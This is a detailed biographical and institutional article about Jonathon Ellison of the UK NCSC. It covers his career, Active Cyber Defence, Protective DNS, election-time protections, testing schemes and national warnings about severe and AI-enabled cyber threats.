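# Jonathon Ellison, Director for National Resilience at the UK National Cyber Security Centre

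## Education and career before the national resilience post

Jonathon Ellison OBE is a UK official who leads national resilience work at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that helps organisations and the public defend themselves against cyber attack. His job is to make government, businesses and critical national infrastructure (such as energy, water, transport and health systems) harder to disrupt. The NCSC's *CYBERUK 2026 Brochure* (2026), the programme for its annual conference in Glasgow in April 2026, lists him as Director for National Resilience and is the latest dated record of his post. No report of a move had surfaced by early December 2026, but that is only weak evidence that he still holds the post, since changes among directors below the chief executive seldom make the news.

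Ellison's first name is spelled two ways online. The NCSC uses "Jonathon", and he signs his articles on its website that way. "Jonathan" appears in the caption to his portrait on *Webinar with Jonathon Ellison OBE* (2025), an events page of the Whitehall & Industry Group (WIG), which brings officials and businesses together. It also appears in the web address of *Jonathon Ellison OBE*, a speaker page for the technology conference London Tech Week. The text of both pages uses "Jonathon", so "Jonathan" appears to be a mistake, but anyone searching for him will need to try both spellings.

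### The NCSC inside GCHQ

GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters) is the UK's intelligence, cyber and security agency. It is best known for signals intelligence, which is intelligence collected from communications and electronic systems. The NCSC is part of GCHQ. According to the NCSC, it was formed in 2016 from separate parts of government, GCHQ and MI5 (the domestic security service) to give the country a single technical authority for cyber security.

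The journalist Peter Norman (2021) called the NCSC an operational division of GCHQ and remarked that it works in two very different worlds. He was reporting a talk that Nicola Hudson, then an NCSC director, gave to the Association of European Journalists in February 2020. Richard Horne's appointment as NCSC chief executive in 2024 came with a seat on GCHQ's board, according to ITPro's *NCSC appoints new CEO*. An NCSC director therefore belongs to an intelligence agency but works largely with outsiders, including companies, regulators, conference audiences and the press.

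The centre influences those outsiders mostly through its expertise. It publishes guidance, runs tools and services, and helps organisations recover after an attack, but it does not police them. *The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* impose security duties on operators of essential services and designate "competent authorities" to oversee them in each sector. The NCSC fills the separate role of incident response team. *PART 2 The National Framework* of the regulations says the enforcement authorities may share information with that team, one another and law enforcement for purposes that include national security and crime prevention.

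If a water company has weak defences, the NCSC can tell it what good security looks like and help if an attacker gets in. Only the authority responsible for water can order the company to improve or penalise it.

The NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework is a set of outcomes against which an operator can measure its own security. Ellison (2025) explained in *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement to strengthen regulation of critical sectors* that operators use the framework to assess and manage their risk, industry professionals provide independent evidence against its outcomes, and regulators can draw on the results in their own sectors. The NCSC therefore sets much of the technical standard but does not enforce it.

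Ellison was writing about the government's plans for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would widen and tighten these duties. He said the new powers would go to regulators and ministers, while the NCSC would still contribute resources and advice. The bill was not yet law in October 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the government proposed a further amendment that month to address AI-enabled cyber risks.

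### Oxford and the unnamed posts

The earliest known fact about Ellison's career is that he read computer science at Lady Margaret Hall, Oxford. This comes from the short biography that WIG published for a webinar in December 2025, which does not give his graduation year or class of degree. Speakers or their offices usually supply such texts, so there is little reason to doubt it. The degree means he came to the work with a technical education, which not all senior officials who deal with technology have.

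There is no record of Ellison's individual posts for an unknown number of years after Oxford. WIG's biography credits him with "multiple senior leadership roles at the intersection between technology and national security" over the whole period, but gives no employer, job title or date. These roles could have been in GCHQ, another agency, a government department or several of these, and they could include his jobs at the NCSC as well as earlier ones. The biography was written for executives and is likely to present his career favourably, and for most of the period there is no list of posts to check the word "senior" against.

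### The OBE of June 2022

The *Birthday Honours 2022 Overseas and International List* (2022), published by the government on 1 June 2022, lists Ellison as a new Officer of the Order of the British Empire (OBE). It gives his position as "Deputy Director, Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office" (FCDO), the UK's foreign ministry, and the reason for the award as "For services to British Foreign Policy".

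The NCSC's Ellison is almost certainly the same man. According to WIG's biography, he received an OBE in the 2022 Queen's Birthday Honours, and the honours list uses the less common spelling of his first name, "Jonathon".

Nothing in the entry concerns cyber security, perhaps partly because GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary, who also heads the FCDO, although GCHQ is not part of that department. Someone at GCHQ could therefore receive an honour for foreign policy, but someone in the FCDO itself could just as easily receive one. The entry does not mention GCHQ or the NCSC, or show where Ellison worked in 2022.

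The wording doesn't help to choose between the two either. About a dozen people on the list, from desk officers to deputy directors, have similarly short entries, with only a grade or generic job title, the department's name and the same phrase about foreign policy. Other FCDO staff have fuller entries. One deputy director, for example, is listed with a named directorate, Protocol, and a citation that mentions the delivery of government events. The list gives no reason for the difference, which could have many causes.

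Some officials have worked in both GCHQ and the FCDO. Adrian Bird, whom the government chose to head the Joint Intelligence Organisation, had held a wide variety of positions in both since entering government service in 1993, according to the official notice *New Head of the Joint Intelligence Organisation Appointed*. Bird's career is not evidence about Ellison's, but it shows why an FCDO title alone does not establish whether an official spent a career in diplomacy, intelligence or both.

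In June 2022 the government described Ellison as a deputy director, the lowest grade in the senior civil service and one below director. The later biographies contain nothing as definite about his early career.

### Interim policy director

Ellison was the NCSC's interim Policy Director before he took charge of national resilience. London Tech Week's speaker page and the 2026 conference brochure contain the same short sentence about the post, and much of the surrounding text is identical, so they evidently derive from a single biography and should count as one source. The claim is still reliable because the NCSC itself printed one of the versions. Neither includes dates for the appointment.

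Ellison most likely held the policy post at some point between February 2020 and April 2025. Hudson joined the NCSC as one of its founding directors in 2016, and *Nicola Hudson*, a profile published by Brunswick, the advisory firm she moved to, gives her NCSC role as Director of Policy. She was still in that role when she spoke to the journalists in February 2020, which leaves little room for an interim director before then. Ellison was signing himself Director of National Resilience by 1 April 2025.

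The honours list may further narrow down when he became a director. If he was a deputy director in June 2022, he probably became a director later. However, departments often promote a deputy for a few months to fill a vacancy, so he could have already served as a director temporarily and returned to the lower grade before the award. Whether he followed Hudson directly is also unknown.

The NCSC has not published a description of the policy director's duties, so what Ellison did in the post is less clear than when he held it. The title has not always covered the same responsibilities. Hudson was Director of Policy and Communications in 2020, but by April 2026 the centre had a separate Director of Communications, Darragh McElroy. Ellison's title mentions only policy, which suggests that he did not run communications, though the two-line biography that gives the title may have shortened it.

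Hudson also sat on GCHQ's Executive Board, but Ellison, as interim holder of the policy post, may not have. The only board he is recorded as sitting on is the NCSC's own, in December 2025, when he was already in the national resilience job. His interim title doesn't indicate whether he wanted the permanent policy job or applied for it.

### The missing dates

None of Ellison's published biographies gives the year he joined GCHQ or the NCSC. He may have worked for one of the bodies that became part of the NCSC in 2016, or he may have arrived years later from elsewhere. His first job after Oxford is also unclear.

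Such gaps are normal for people who work in or near intelligence. A full account of who worked where, and when, would help a hostile service choose people to approach, and it could hint at what an agency was working on at the time. The NCSC is the most public part of GCHQ, but its *Annual Review 2020* (2020) says that it cannot disclose all its work because it is part of a national security organisation.

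James Babbage, the first commander of the National Cyber Force, is a more extreme case. The force carries out the UK's offensive cyber operations. Babbage had been a GCHQ officer for nearly 30 years before the government publicly acknowledged his identity in early 2023, according to The Record's *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force*.

The biographies of Ellison's colleagues in the 2026 brochure follow a similar pattern. Horne and Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer, came from the private sector, and their entries name their former positions and employers (PwC and Barclays for Horne, NCC Group for Whitehouse). Paul Chichester, the director of operations, has spent more than 25 years in the government's intelligence and security community, but his entry describes only a variety of offensive and defensive cyber roles.

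The published account of Ellison's early career resembles Chichester's much more than Horne's. This could reflect a long career inside government or a biography cut to four sentences for a conference programme. An agency can choose to publish an official's earlier jobs, and the same brochure names the senior MI5 post that Anne Keast-Butler held before she became GCHQ's director. For Ellison, the agency has released one interim title without a date.

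## Director for National Resilience and Future Technology

By May 2024 Ellison was the NCSC's Director for National Resilience and Future Technology. An NCSC press release, which appears in UK Defence Journal's *NCSC ramps up support for those at risk during election* (2024), quotes him under that title. The timeline in the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) lists the director, by title only, as attending the RSA Conference, a large security industry event in the US, on 6 May. This is the earliest dated reference to him in the post.

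### When he took over

No announcement of the appointment has been found. An earlier director, Paul Maddinson, held a similar job in May 2021. The NCSC (2021) agenda for that year's CYBERUK conference lists him as "Director, National Resilience and Strategy" in a session on ransomware in schools and as "Director, Strategy & Resilience" in one on the health service.

Ellison therefore became the director for resilience between May 2021 and May 2024. He was a deputy director in June 2022, which makes the later part of that period more likely. The same agenda shows Nicola Hudson still running policy and communications, so Ellison was probably interim policy director during those three years too. He may have taken over directly from Maddinson, but someone else may have held the job in between, or the NCSC may have redefined it.

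London Tech Week's biography of Ellison gives the "Future Technology" title, but the heading above it reads "Director for National Resilience & Strategy". That second title is nearly identical to Maddinson's old one, and no NCSC document from 2024 uses it for Ellison. The organisers may have copied an out-of-date title, or the NCSC may have used both for a time. The 2024 press release is the more reliable source.

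### The two halves of the job

According to the biography, the resilience half of the role covered government, critical national infrastructure and organisations of all sizes across the economy. Resilience here means being able to withstand a cyber attack, keep essential work going and recover afterwards. The NCSC did not record which director ran each piece of work that year, but several pieces closely fit the biography's description.

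The NCSC helped set up a government coordination centre in September 2023 to handle vulnerabilities and incidents across departments. Departments also submitted their first annual assessments of critical systems, using the Cyber Assessment Framework. The NCSC ran "Trust Groups" for larger organisations, in which nearly 300 heads of security discussed shared problems such as weak suppliers. Its main offer to other organisations was Cyber Essentials, a certificate for those that put five basic technical controls in place.

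Companies and public bodies earned 33,836 of these certificates in the year, a rise of 20%. Insurers found that organisations with the controls were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance, although organisations that get a certificate are probably more careful in other ways too. The NCSC was unimpressed by the take-up and pointed out that millions of organisations had no certificate.

The NCSC's incident team supported victims in 430 incidents between September 2023 and August 2024, up from 371 the year before. It classed 89 as nationally significant and put 12 of those at the top end of its scale, three times as many as in the previous year. The NCSC concluded that the gap between the threat and the country's defences was widening.

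The other half of the job, "Future Tech", is less well documented. The biography describes it as a programme to deliver long-term resilience by securing the technology that underpins the country's cyber security, but no NCSC source found so far lists its projects. The 2024 review has a chapter on evolving technology that covers AI security and quantum-resistant encryption, but it doesn't mention a Future Tech programme. In *CYBERUK 2024*, GCHQ's director, Keast-Butler (2024), gave generative AI as an example of "future tech", but she may have meant only future technology in general.

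The nearest thing to a documented example of Ellison's technology work is his attendance at the RSA Conference for a roundtable with CISA, the US cyber security agency, on joint global guidelines for AI security. These were most likely the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the NCSC had published in November 2023 with 21 other agencies and ministries. They cover how to design, develop and deploy AI systems securely. By late 2024 the NCSC was working with the UK's technology department to turn them into a voluntary code of practice and a global standard. There is no public record of what Ellison contributed at the roundtable.

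### How Active Cyber Defence works

Active Cyber Defence is the only resilience programme the biography names. It is a set of largely automated services that counter "commodity" attacks, the common kind that criminals launch at many targets with widely available tools.

The programme was several years old when Ellison took charge of it. Levy (2016), then the NCSC's technical director, set out the original plan in *Active Cyber Defence*. Government would be the "guinea pig", and industry would be asked to adopt only what had worked there. Levy did not expect the measures to stop carefully targeted attacks, at least initially, but hoped they would remove enough routine attacks for skilled defenders to concentrate on the rest.

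One of the main services is Protective DNS. DNS, the domain name system, is often described as the internet's address book, because it turns the names that people type or click into the numerical addresses that computers use. Suppose that a council employee receives an email about a tax refund and clicks on the link, which leads to a fake login page:

1. The employee's laptop has the name of the site but not its numerical address. It sends the name to a recursive resolver, a server that finds addresses for other machines. The council has set up its network to use the NCSC's resolver.
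2. The resolver checks the name against a blocklist of domains that the NCSC believes to be malicious. The technical term for this list is a response policy zone.
3. If the name is not on the list, the resolver looks up the address in the normal way and the page loads.
4. If the name is on the list, the resolver withholds the address. The browser has nowhere to connect to, so the employee never sees the page and can't type a password into it.

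In WiredGov's *Protective DNS service for the UK public sector* (2016), the NCSC explained that the service would protect users by "simply not resolving" malicious domains. *Considerations for Protective DNS Server* (2026), a technical draft about protective DNS in general, describes resolvers that instead return a safe substitute address.

The filter can also help after an attacker has got in. Malicious software often needs to contact a server its operators control, and it may look up that server by name. The blocklist includes such command-and-control domains, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Sector DNS*, so the software may fail to get its instructions.

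A filter like this depends on the quality of its list, which Levy planned to build from industry data, patterns in the lookups, reports of forged email and the NCSC's "sovereign capabilities". The Record's *GCHQ to protect UK election candidates' phones from cyberattacks* (2024) reported that the sources include sensitive ones available only to the security agencies. Access to these sources is the clearest advantage of having an intelligence agency run the service, since a commercial supplier could not collect the same information.

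Some threats can also get past it. A new phishing site will load until someone lists it, and malware that already has a numerical address does not need DNS. Levy acknowledged that attackers might respond by running their own name servers.

Protective DNS started in 2017 and is free to use. The Cabinet Office made it mandatory for central government departments, according to the NCSC's *Protective Domain Name Service (PDNS)*. Nominet, which runs the .uk domain registry, originally operated it. In April 2024 the NCSC awarded a three-year contract to the US internet company Cloudflare, which was to take over that September with the consultancy Accenture. By then the service covered more than 1,400 organisations, according to Horton (2024), in *NCSC awards PDNS delivery to Cloudflare*. It had handled over 2.5 trillion lookups and blocked access to 1.5 million malicious domains. The count of blocked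 domains does not measure how many attacks the service stopped or how many people it protected.

The other main services tackle different stages of the same kinds of attack. The NCSC figures below cover the year to August 2024 or show the position at the end of that year.

| Service | What it does | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Takedown | Gets hosting companies to remove malicious sites | 2.2 million malicious campaigns, up from 1.8 million |
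| Suspicious Email Reporting Service | Lets the public forward possible scams for removal | Over 10.5 million reports |
| Early Warning | Alerts organisations to threats on their own networks | 11,190 organisations, up 29% |
| Web Check | Finds common weaknesses in websites | Over 4,000 organisations |
| Mail Check | Helps organisations stop others forging their email | Over 3,800 organisations |
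| Share and Defend | Sends lists of malicious domains to internet providers for blocking | About half of the UK public |

Mail Check relies heavily on a standard called DMARC. Under DMARC, the owner of a domain publishes a rule for what other mail servers should do, such as reject the message, when a message claims to come from that domain but fails the checks. About 60% of the 34,600 domains in Mail Check had DMARC protection in 2024.

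Share and Defend, which the NCSC launched in May 2024, extended the blocking of malicious domains well beyond the public sector. Levy had proposed a similar scheme in 2016, in which internet providers would filter harmful sites for home customers by default, with an easy way to opt out. He rejected the charge of censorship, arguing that the list would cover only security threats and that anyone could opt out.

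It is difficult to say how much harm all this prevents. The NCSC reports that the share of global phishing averaged between 1% and 2% in 2024, against more than 5% in 2016. This probably refers to phishing sites on UK servers, in which case the fall suggests that the Takedown service has made the UK a worse place to host them. But criminals can move to servers abroad and still target people in the UK. There is also little outside evidence. *UK Active Cyber Defence* (Stevens, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a King's College London study, attributed to the NCSC itself the claim that the programme had reduced cybercrime against government.

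### Active Cyber Defence 2.0

Ellison and Whitehouse signed *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0*, the NCSC's announcement of a redesign, on 2 August 2024. They argued that the range of services had changed little since 2017, while the threat, the abilities of the organisations using them and the products on sale had all changed. The post gives Ellison's title as "NCSC Director of National Resilience", without "and Future Technology". That part of his title was later dropped, but the post is only weak evidence that this had happened by August 2024, because organisations often update job titles on old web pages.

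In the post, Whitehouse and Ellison set two rules for the next generation of services. The NCSC would build a service only where its position in government, powers, capabilities or ability to work at scale let it do what the market could not. It would also aim to hand over most successful new services to another part of government or a private company within three years. Whitehouse and Ellison also asked whether services that had mainly served the public sector should now be offered more widely.

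They began with Web Check, Mail Check and Early Warning, which help organisations manage their "attack surface", meaning everything they expose to the internet that an attacker could probe. Whitehouse and Ellison still believed that reducing this exposure was one of the most efficient ways to improve resilience, but they questioned who should provide the tools. They invited companies to run experiments with the NCSC.

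The NCSC decided to leave two of the three services to the market. It announced in 2025 that it would retire Web Check and Mail Check by 31 March 2026 and advised users to find alternatives, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Set to Retire Web Check and Mail Check Tools* (2025). The official who ran the services justified the decision with the first of the 2024 rules and said it would free up resources for new work. The NCSC kept Early Warning, according to Red Sift's *A guide to NCSC Mail Check and Web Check changes*, although Red Sift is a security company with an interest in winning the displaced users.

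The policy makes sense for an organisation with limited staff, since it avoids duplicating products that companies already sell. But both tools were free, and a small council or charity that can't afford a replacement may stop checking. It is unclear how many of the roughly 4,000 organisations using each tool found an alternative, or whether Ellison personally decided to close the tools, though he had put his name to the policy behind the decision.

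### The 2024 general election

Politicians' personal phones and email accounts were a particular worry before the general election of July 2024. A candidate's own phone often lacks the organisational defences that usually protect an official's work laptop. According to Computer Weekly, a hacking group linked to Russia's FSB security service had targeted MPs from all parties since at least 2015. It emerged in March 2024 that a Chinese state group had targeted the email accounts of more than 40 parliamentarians.

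On 15 May, seven weeks before polling day, the NCSC launched Personal Internet Protection, which applied the idea behind Protective DNS to the personal devices of people at high risk. Users signed up through an online portal and then loaded a configuration onto their device, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Expands Election Cybersecurity to Safeguard Candidates and Officials* (2024). The device then sent its DNS lookups to a filtering server. If the user tried to visit a blocklisted domain, the service warned them and blocked the connection. According to The Record, it could also stop spyware on a phone from reaching its operators' servers.

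The scheme was voluntary and open to people other than candidates. The NCSC's definition of high-risk people included elected representatives, activists, political staff, and people working in academia, journalism and law.

Ellison was the NCSC's spokesman for the launch. In the press release he called people with important roles in democracy "an attractive target for cyber actors" and urged eligible people to sign up and follow the centre's guidance. The quotation is a standard official one and doesn't show what part he played in designing the service. The NCSC later said it had sped up the service's development because of the election.

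A companion service, Account Registration, let people register their personal accounts so that the NCSC could alert them if it learned of an incident affecting one. These alerts could help where a DNS filter can't, such as when a criminal uses a stolen password from another computer. The NCSC offered both services to all parliamentary candidates.

It also extended Active Cyber Defence services to political parties and suppliers of election management systems, and took part in government exercises to rehearse possible incidents. It worked with international partners to publish advice for civil society groups with few resources to defend themselves.

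The NCSC has not published how many people signed up to Personal Internet Protection. The press release said that thousands of people were eligible. Sims's *NCSC ramps up cyber support for political candidates ahead of General Election* cites 2.5 trillion lookups and 1.5 million blocked domains, but those totals are for the older service for organisations.

A DNS server receives the name of every site that a device asks it to find, so some people, such as journalists or lawyers, may have had reason not to use one run by part of GCHQ. Levy had anticipated this kind of suspicion in 2016, when he wrote that nobody was "daft enough" to suggest GCHQ should run DNS for the whole country. A voluntary scheme for a limited group is much narrower, but it still depends on people trusting the agency with their personal devices.

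The NCSC reported that the election passed without any major cyber incident or information operation that had a notable impact on the result. This is little evidence of whether Personal Internet Protection worked, because the outcome might have been the same without it. The centre continued to promote the services to politicians after the election, working with Parliament's security staff and the Cabinet Office.

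## Director for National Resilience in 2025 and 2026

Ellison's job title and the published description of his duties both became shorter after 2024. The older biography, on London Tech Week's website, lists the Future Tech programme among his duties. *The Next Decade* (2026), the NCSC's brochure for CYBERUK 2026, gives his title only as Director for National Resilience. It still lists Active Cyber Defence among his responsibilities but doesn't mention Future Tech.

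ISC2, a professional body for cyber security, used the shorter title in its report on the May 2025 CYBERUK conference. This is the earliest record of the title outside the NCSC's own web pages, which are weak evidence of the date. The title therefore probably changed between May 2024 and May 2025.

The NCSC has not publicly explained the change. It may have given Future Tech to another director, merged it into other work or ended it. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer, would be an obvious choice to take it over, but he had been in his post since late 2023, so he and Ellison both had technology responsibilities in 2024. An editor could have cut the sentence about Future Tech to save space, but that would not explain the new title.

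Ellison also sits on the NCSC's board, according to WIG's biography for his December 2025 webinar. This suggests he has a say in running the whole centre, though the biography does not describe the board's powers. He presumably reports to Richard Horne, the chief executive, but none of his biographies gives a reporting line. The brochure also lists Chris Ensor as Deputy Director, National Resilience Capability, responsible for building up skills, research and the security industry. Ensor's title suggests he works under Ellison, but the brochure doesn't confirm it.

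### Two testing schemes

CYBERUK 2025 took place in Manchester shortly after cyber attacks on several UK retailers. Pat McFadden, a senior minister, told the conference that the attacks should be a "wake-up call". Ellison announced two schemes at the conference, one to test products and one to test organisations.

The first, Cyber Resilience Test Facilities, is a national network of NCSC-approved laboratories and companies. Rowe writes in *Cyber Resilience Test, Simulation schemes* that technology vendors can use them to demonstrate how well their products withstand attack. The facilities carry out independent audits using a consistent method, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Launches New Cybersecurity Assessment Initiatives to Drive Secure by Design* (2025), and assess products against principles instead of a traditional compliance checklist.

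An assessor using a checklist might ask whether an internet-connected pump controller has a particular type of password protection, while one using a principle would ask whether the vendor can show that an outsider can't take control of it, whatever protection the vendor uses. Principles make it easier to assess unusual products that have no checklist. techUK's *NCSC announce new measures to boost confidence in cyber resilience* lists the wider range of products as one of the scheme's benefits. However, assessors have to use more judgement, so two of them may reach different conclusions about the same product.

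The second scheme, Cyber Adversary Simulation, tests an organisation's people and procedures as well as its technology. The NCSC approves companies to carry out realistic attacks on clients that have agreed to them. The companies examine whether the client can prevent, detect and respond to an attack. In a typical exercise of this kind, the testers might:

1. Try to get into an energy company's office network, for instance with a fake email to an employee.
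2. If they succeed, move towards the systems that control its equipment while the company's security team tries to spot them.
3. Observe what the team does after it notices them, including how quickly it can cut them off and whether managers know who is allowed to shut a system down.

A company with good software may still do badly at the third stage, and an audit of its products would not reveal this. However, a simulation covers only the methods the testers try, and its results go out of date as staff and systems change.

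In his statement, Ellison said the test facilities would let consumers "be more confident in the security of connected products" and the simulations would help defend the most critical infrastructure. Both schemes follow the thinking behind Active Cyber Defence 2.0, since the NCSC sets the standard and leaves most of the work to the market. The NCSC planned to launch the simulation scheme in early summer 2025. It is unclear how many organisations have used either scheme or whether they became more secure as a result.

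### The attacks on Polish energy

In late December 2025, attackers targeted Poland's energy system in a coordinated operation. They hit two combined heat and power plants and systems for managing renewable electricity at several sites, according to Computer Weekly. TechRound mentions only one heat and power plant.

The attackers concentrated on the communications between renewable energy sites and the companies that distribute the electricity. A distributor that loses contact with a wind farm may be unable to monitor or adjust its output, even if the turbines are still turning. SC Media UK reported that the attackers also tried to use DynoWiper, malware built to destroy data.

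The cyberattacks on Poland's energy infrastructure did not cause a blackout or destabilise the national energy system, according to the Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure*. Nearly 500,000 people could have lost their heating in midwinter, according to the Polish news site Onet, cited in ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. The Polish government had an interest in reassuring the public, but SC Media UK also said the attack did not cause widespread disruption. Neither account rules out damage at individual sites.

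Donald Tusk, Poland's prime minister, said Russian intelligence might have been involved but gave no hard evidence. The UK and the EU later formally blamed Centre 16 of Russia's FSB. Computer Weekly's report also mentions the GRU, Russian military intelligence.

Ellison responded in a February 2026 LinkedIn post that attacks on everyday services "may sound far-fetched, but we know it's not", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Issues Warning Over “Severe” Cyber-Attacks Targeting Critical National Infrastructure*. He told UK operators to "act now" and recommended the Cyber Assessment Framework and recent NCSC guidance on severe cyber threat.

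The guidance includes extra defensive measures that operators might take if the threat to the UK increased. SecurityBrief UK quotes Ellison as warning that such measures "cannot be improvised under pressure". For example, a water company might want to disconnect its pumps from its office network during an attack, but it can do this safely only if it already knows which functions depend on the connection and whether staff can run the pumps by hand.

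The Polish case is good evidence that a hostile state is willing to attack civilian energy supplies in winter, but weaker evidence that such an attack would succeed in the UK. Ellison argued that strong resilience and recovery plans make an attack less likely to work and less harmful if it does. Poland's experience fits that argument, and Tusk credited the country's defensive systems, but it is hard to tell how much of the outcome was due to them rather than to the attackers' mistakes.

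Ellison also spoke for the NCSC in an alert about Russian-aligned hacktivists, politically motivated hackers who may not work directly for a state. He said denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until real users can't reach it, "may be technically simple" but could have a significant impact, according to TechRepublic's *NCSC Warns of Increased Russian Hacktivist Threat to UK Online Services*. The NCSC warned in the same alert that some groups were moving on to operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment.

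### The post of 20 April 2026

Two days before CYBERUK 2026 opened, Ellison made the wider case for preparing for severe cyber threat in a post on the NCSC's website. The passages Page (2026) quotes in *NCSC sounds resilience warning as cyberattacks threaten real-world disruption* are the most reliable guide to his wording.

Ellison wrote that recent incidents showed that "highly capable threat actors are increasing both their intent and their ability" to disrupt organisations of national economic significance. He concluded that organisations must treat severe cyber threat as "a credible and pressing risk", meaning a threat beyond the routine crime and spying that most large organisations already expect. The page describes incidents that could stop systems for long periods, cause heavy financial losses and in some cases endanger the public.

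The next step was to plan for continued operation. If a capable attacker is likely to get in eventually, a company that has spent everything on keeping attackers out will have little to fall back on. It also needs to know how to operate without its main systems and how to rebuild them.

This step depends on rehearsal for a rare disaster being worth its cost. A company with a limited budget could reasonably decide that better prevention would save it more money. Ellison aimed his argument at organisations such as hospitals and power stations, where the case for resilience is strongest because a long stoppage would do exceptional damage. The case is weaker for a business whose customers could easily go elsewhere.

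"Preparing for this is a leadership responsibility," he wrote. A security team can recommend that a factory be able to run without its central computer system, but it usually can't approve the expense or decide how much lost production is acceptable. Ellison argued that preparation would protect an organisation's value, reputation and operations, and would help the country by keeping essential services going.

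The second reason may not persuade every board, because a company pays the full cost of its own preparations while its customers and suppliers bear much of the harm if it stops working. Ellison's post could appeal to leaders' sense of public duty but could not require them to spend the money.

The detailed instructions come from NCSC guidance that was already available when Ellison wrote his February post. Thompson (2026) summarises it in *When the NCSC Says Act Now, Boards Should Listen*, but works for Northdoor, a technology company that offers help with such preparations, and mixes the official advice with personal opinion, so the details are less certain than Ellison's quoted words. According to Thompson, organisations should identify their most critical systems, plan to work without them, and practise isolating and rebuilding parts of their networks. They should also revisit the Cyber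 Assessment Framework, because defences that are adequate in normal conditions may not hold against a sustained attack by a capable group.

The NCSC later published separate guidance, *Disruptive cyber attacks*, on preparing for an attack and recovering from one. It divides recovery into immediate activities, a period of recovery and investigation, and a rebuild. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* includes advice for organisations to practise restarting systems and restoring them from backups, since a written plan is not enough.

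### What Ellison has said about AI

Reports of the April post say that frontier AI makes severe attacks more likely. According to Page, the NCSC warned that the most capable AI models were starting to lower the barrier to entry for attackers, speed up their operations and make them harder to stop. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC calls for stronger cyber readiness* also mentions greater speed and scale. Neither quotes Ellison on the subject. He may well have made the point himself, since both were covering the same publication, but it is safest to treat it as the NCSC's view.

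The point about lower barriers extends the argument in his post. Ellison wrote about highly capable attackers, in practice often states or the most skilled criminal groups. If AI can do work that used to need a team of experts, organisations may also have to prepare for severe attacks by less skilled groups. States would benefit too, mostly by attacking more targets at once.

New evidence for this came in April 2026, when the government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, was substantially better at offensive cyber work than any model it had tested before. It also found that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports these findings. The letter recommended the same basic precautions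 against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, including Cyber Essentials and the Early Warning service. Those measures suit ordinary companies facing common attacks, but Ellison was asking nationally important organisations to do considerably more.

The techUK article links to a blog post by Ellison, but the article is dated 16 April, four days before the post that Page reported. techUK may have added the link later, or Ellison may have written an earlier post, which could contain more of his own views on AI.

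### The regulation panel and the bill

The CYBERUK 2026 programme listed Ellison as chair of a panel called "Secure By Law: How Regulation Shapes the Nation's Cyber Future" on 23 April, the event's second day. The planned speakers were Natalie Black of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator; Rod Latham, director of cyber security at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT); Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security; and a representative of the Australian Cyber Security Centre. They were due to discuss how recent cyber security laws had affected the organisations that people rely on.

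The choice of speakers suited an agency that advises but does not enforce. Ofcom could talk about supervising companies, DSIT about writing the rules, and the foreign officials about their own countries' laws. Ellison's role was to run the discussion, so the programme is not evidence of his opinions on any particular rule.

His support for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is clearer from his own statements. In the February LinkedIn post he called it "a critical step towards managing the UK's collective vulnerability", but he warned that the threat was not static and advised operators to keep track of it, implying that complying with the law would not be enough. A serving official would be expected to support a government bill in public, so his endorsement is little evidence of how well it will work.

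The government introduced the bill in November 2025, according to NCC Group's *The UK introduces the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025). The bill builds on the 2018 network and information systems regulations and covers essential, digital and managed services and their supply chains. An attacker who breaks into a managed service provider, a company that runs computer systems for other organisations, may be able to reach many of its clients.

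The bill partly addresses the weakness of a voluntary appeal to leaders by giving the organisations it covers a legal reason to invest. But it may not cover every company whose failure would hurt the economy. A supermarket chain, for example, could fall outside the regulated groups.

Much will also depend on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an act. DSIT planned a workshop on these rules at CYBERUK 2026, before a formal consultation later in the year. *UK Sovereign Cyber Defence*, by e2e-assure, notes that the bill featured after the conference in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme for a new session of Parliament. The bill was still not law in October 2026, the latest month for which its status is clear. Operators do not have to meet the new duties until the bill passes and the detailed rules take effect, though they can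 prepare for them now.

### Is the UK prepared?

The NCSC's figures support Ellison's concern about capable attackers. Horne said in June 2026 that, in the year to May, the centre had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations that support it. The NCSC believed about 75% had links to states, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, RUSI's summary of his lecture at the defence think tank. These figures show that states are targeting the UK's infrastructure, but not how many incidents interrupted a service. Some could have been attempts to steal information or gain access for later use.

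In November, the NCSC warned in the headline of *Cyber chief* (2026) that the UK was facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI could find and exploit, and called for urgent investment.

If that forecast is right, many operators have little time to replace old control systems. The work can take years, particularly at a site that has to keep running throughout. The forecast also strengthens the case for Ellison's emphasis on continued operation, because an organisation that can't replace a weak system in time can still practise working without it. But rehearsals don't remove the weakness, and an organisation could use its recovery plan as an excuse to put off expensive repairs.

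In a survey of MPs by the security company NCC Group, 51% thought the UK was failing to keep up with cyber risks and 47% thought it was unprepared for a major attack on critical infrastructure. *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reported the results on 17 November, after attackers had tampered with supermarket refrigeration systems in Europe and spoiled food. The survey measures political opinion, not the state of the UK's defences, and NCC Group sells services that would be in greater demand if the government acted on the results.

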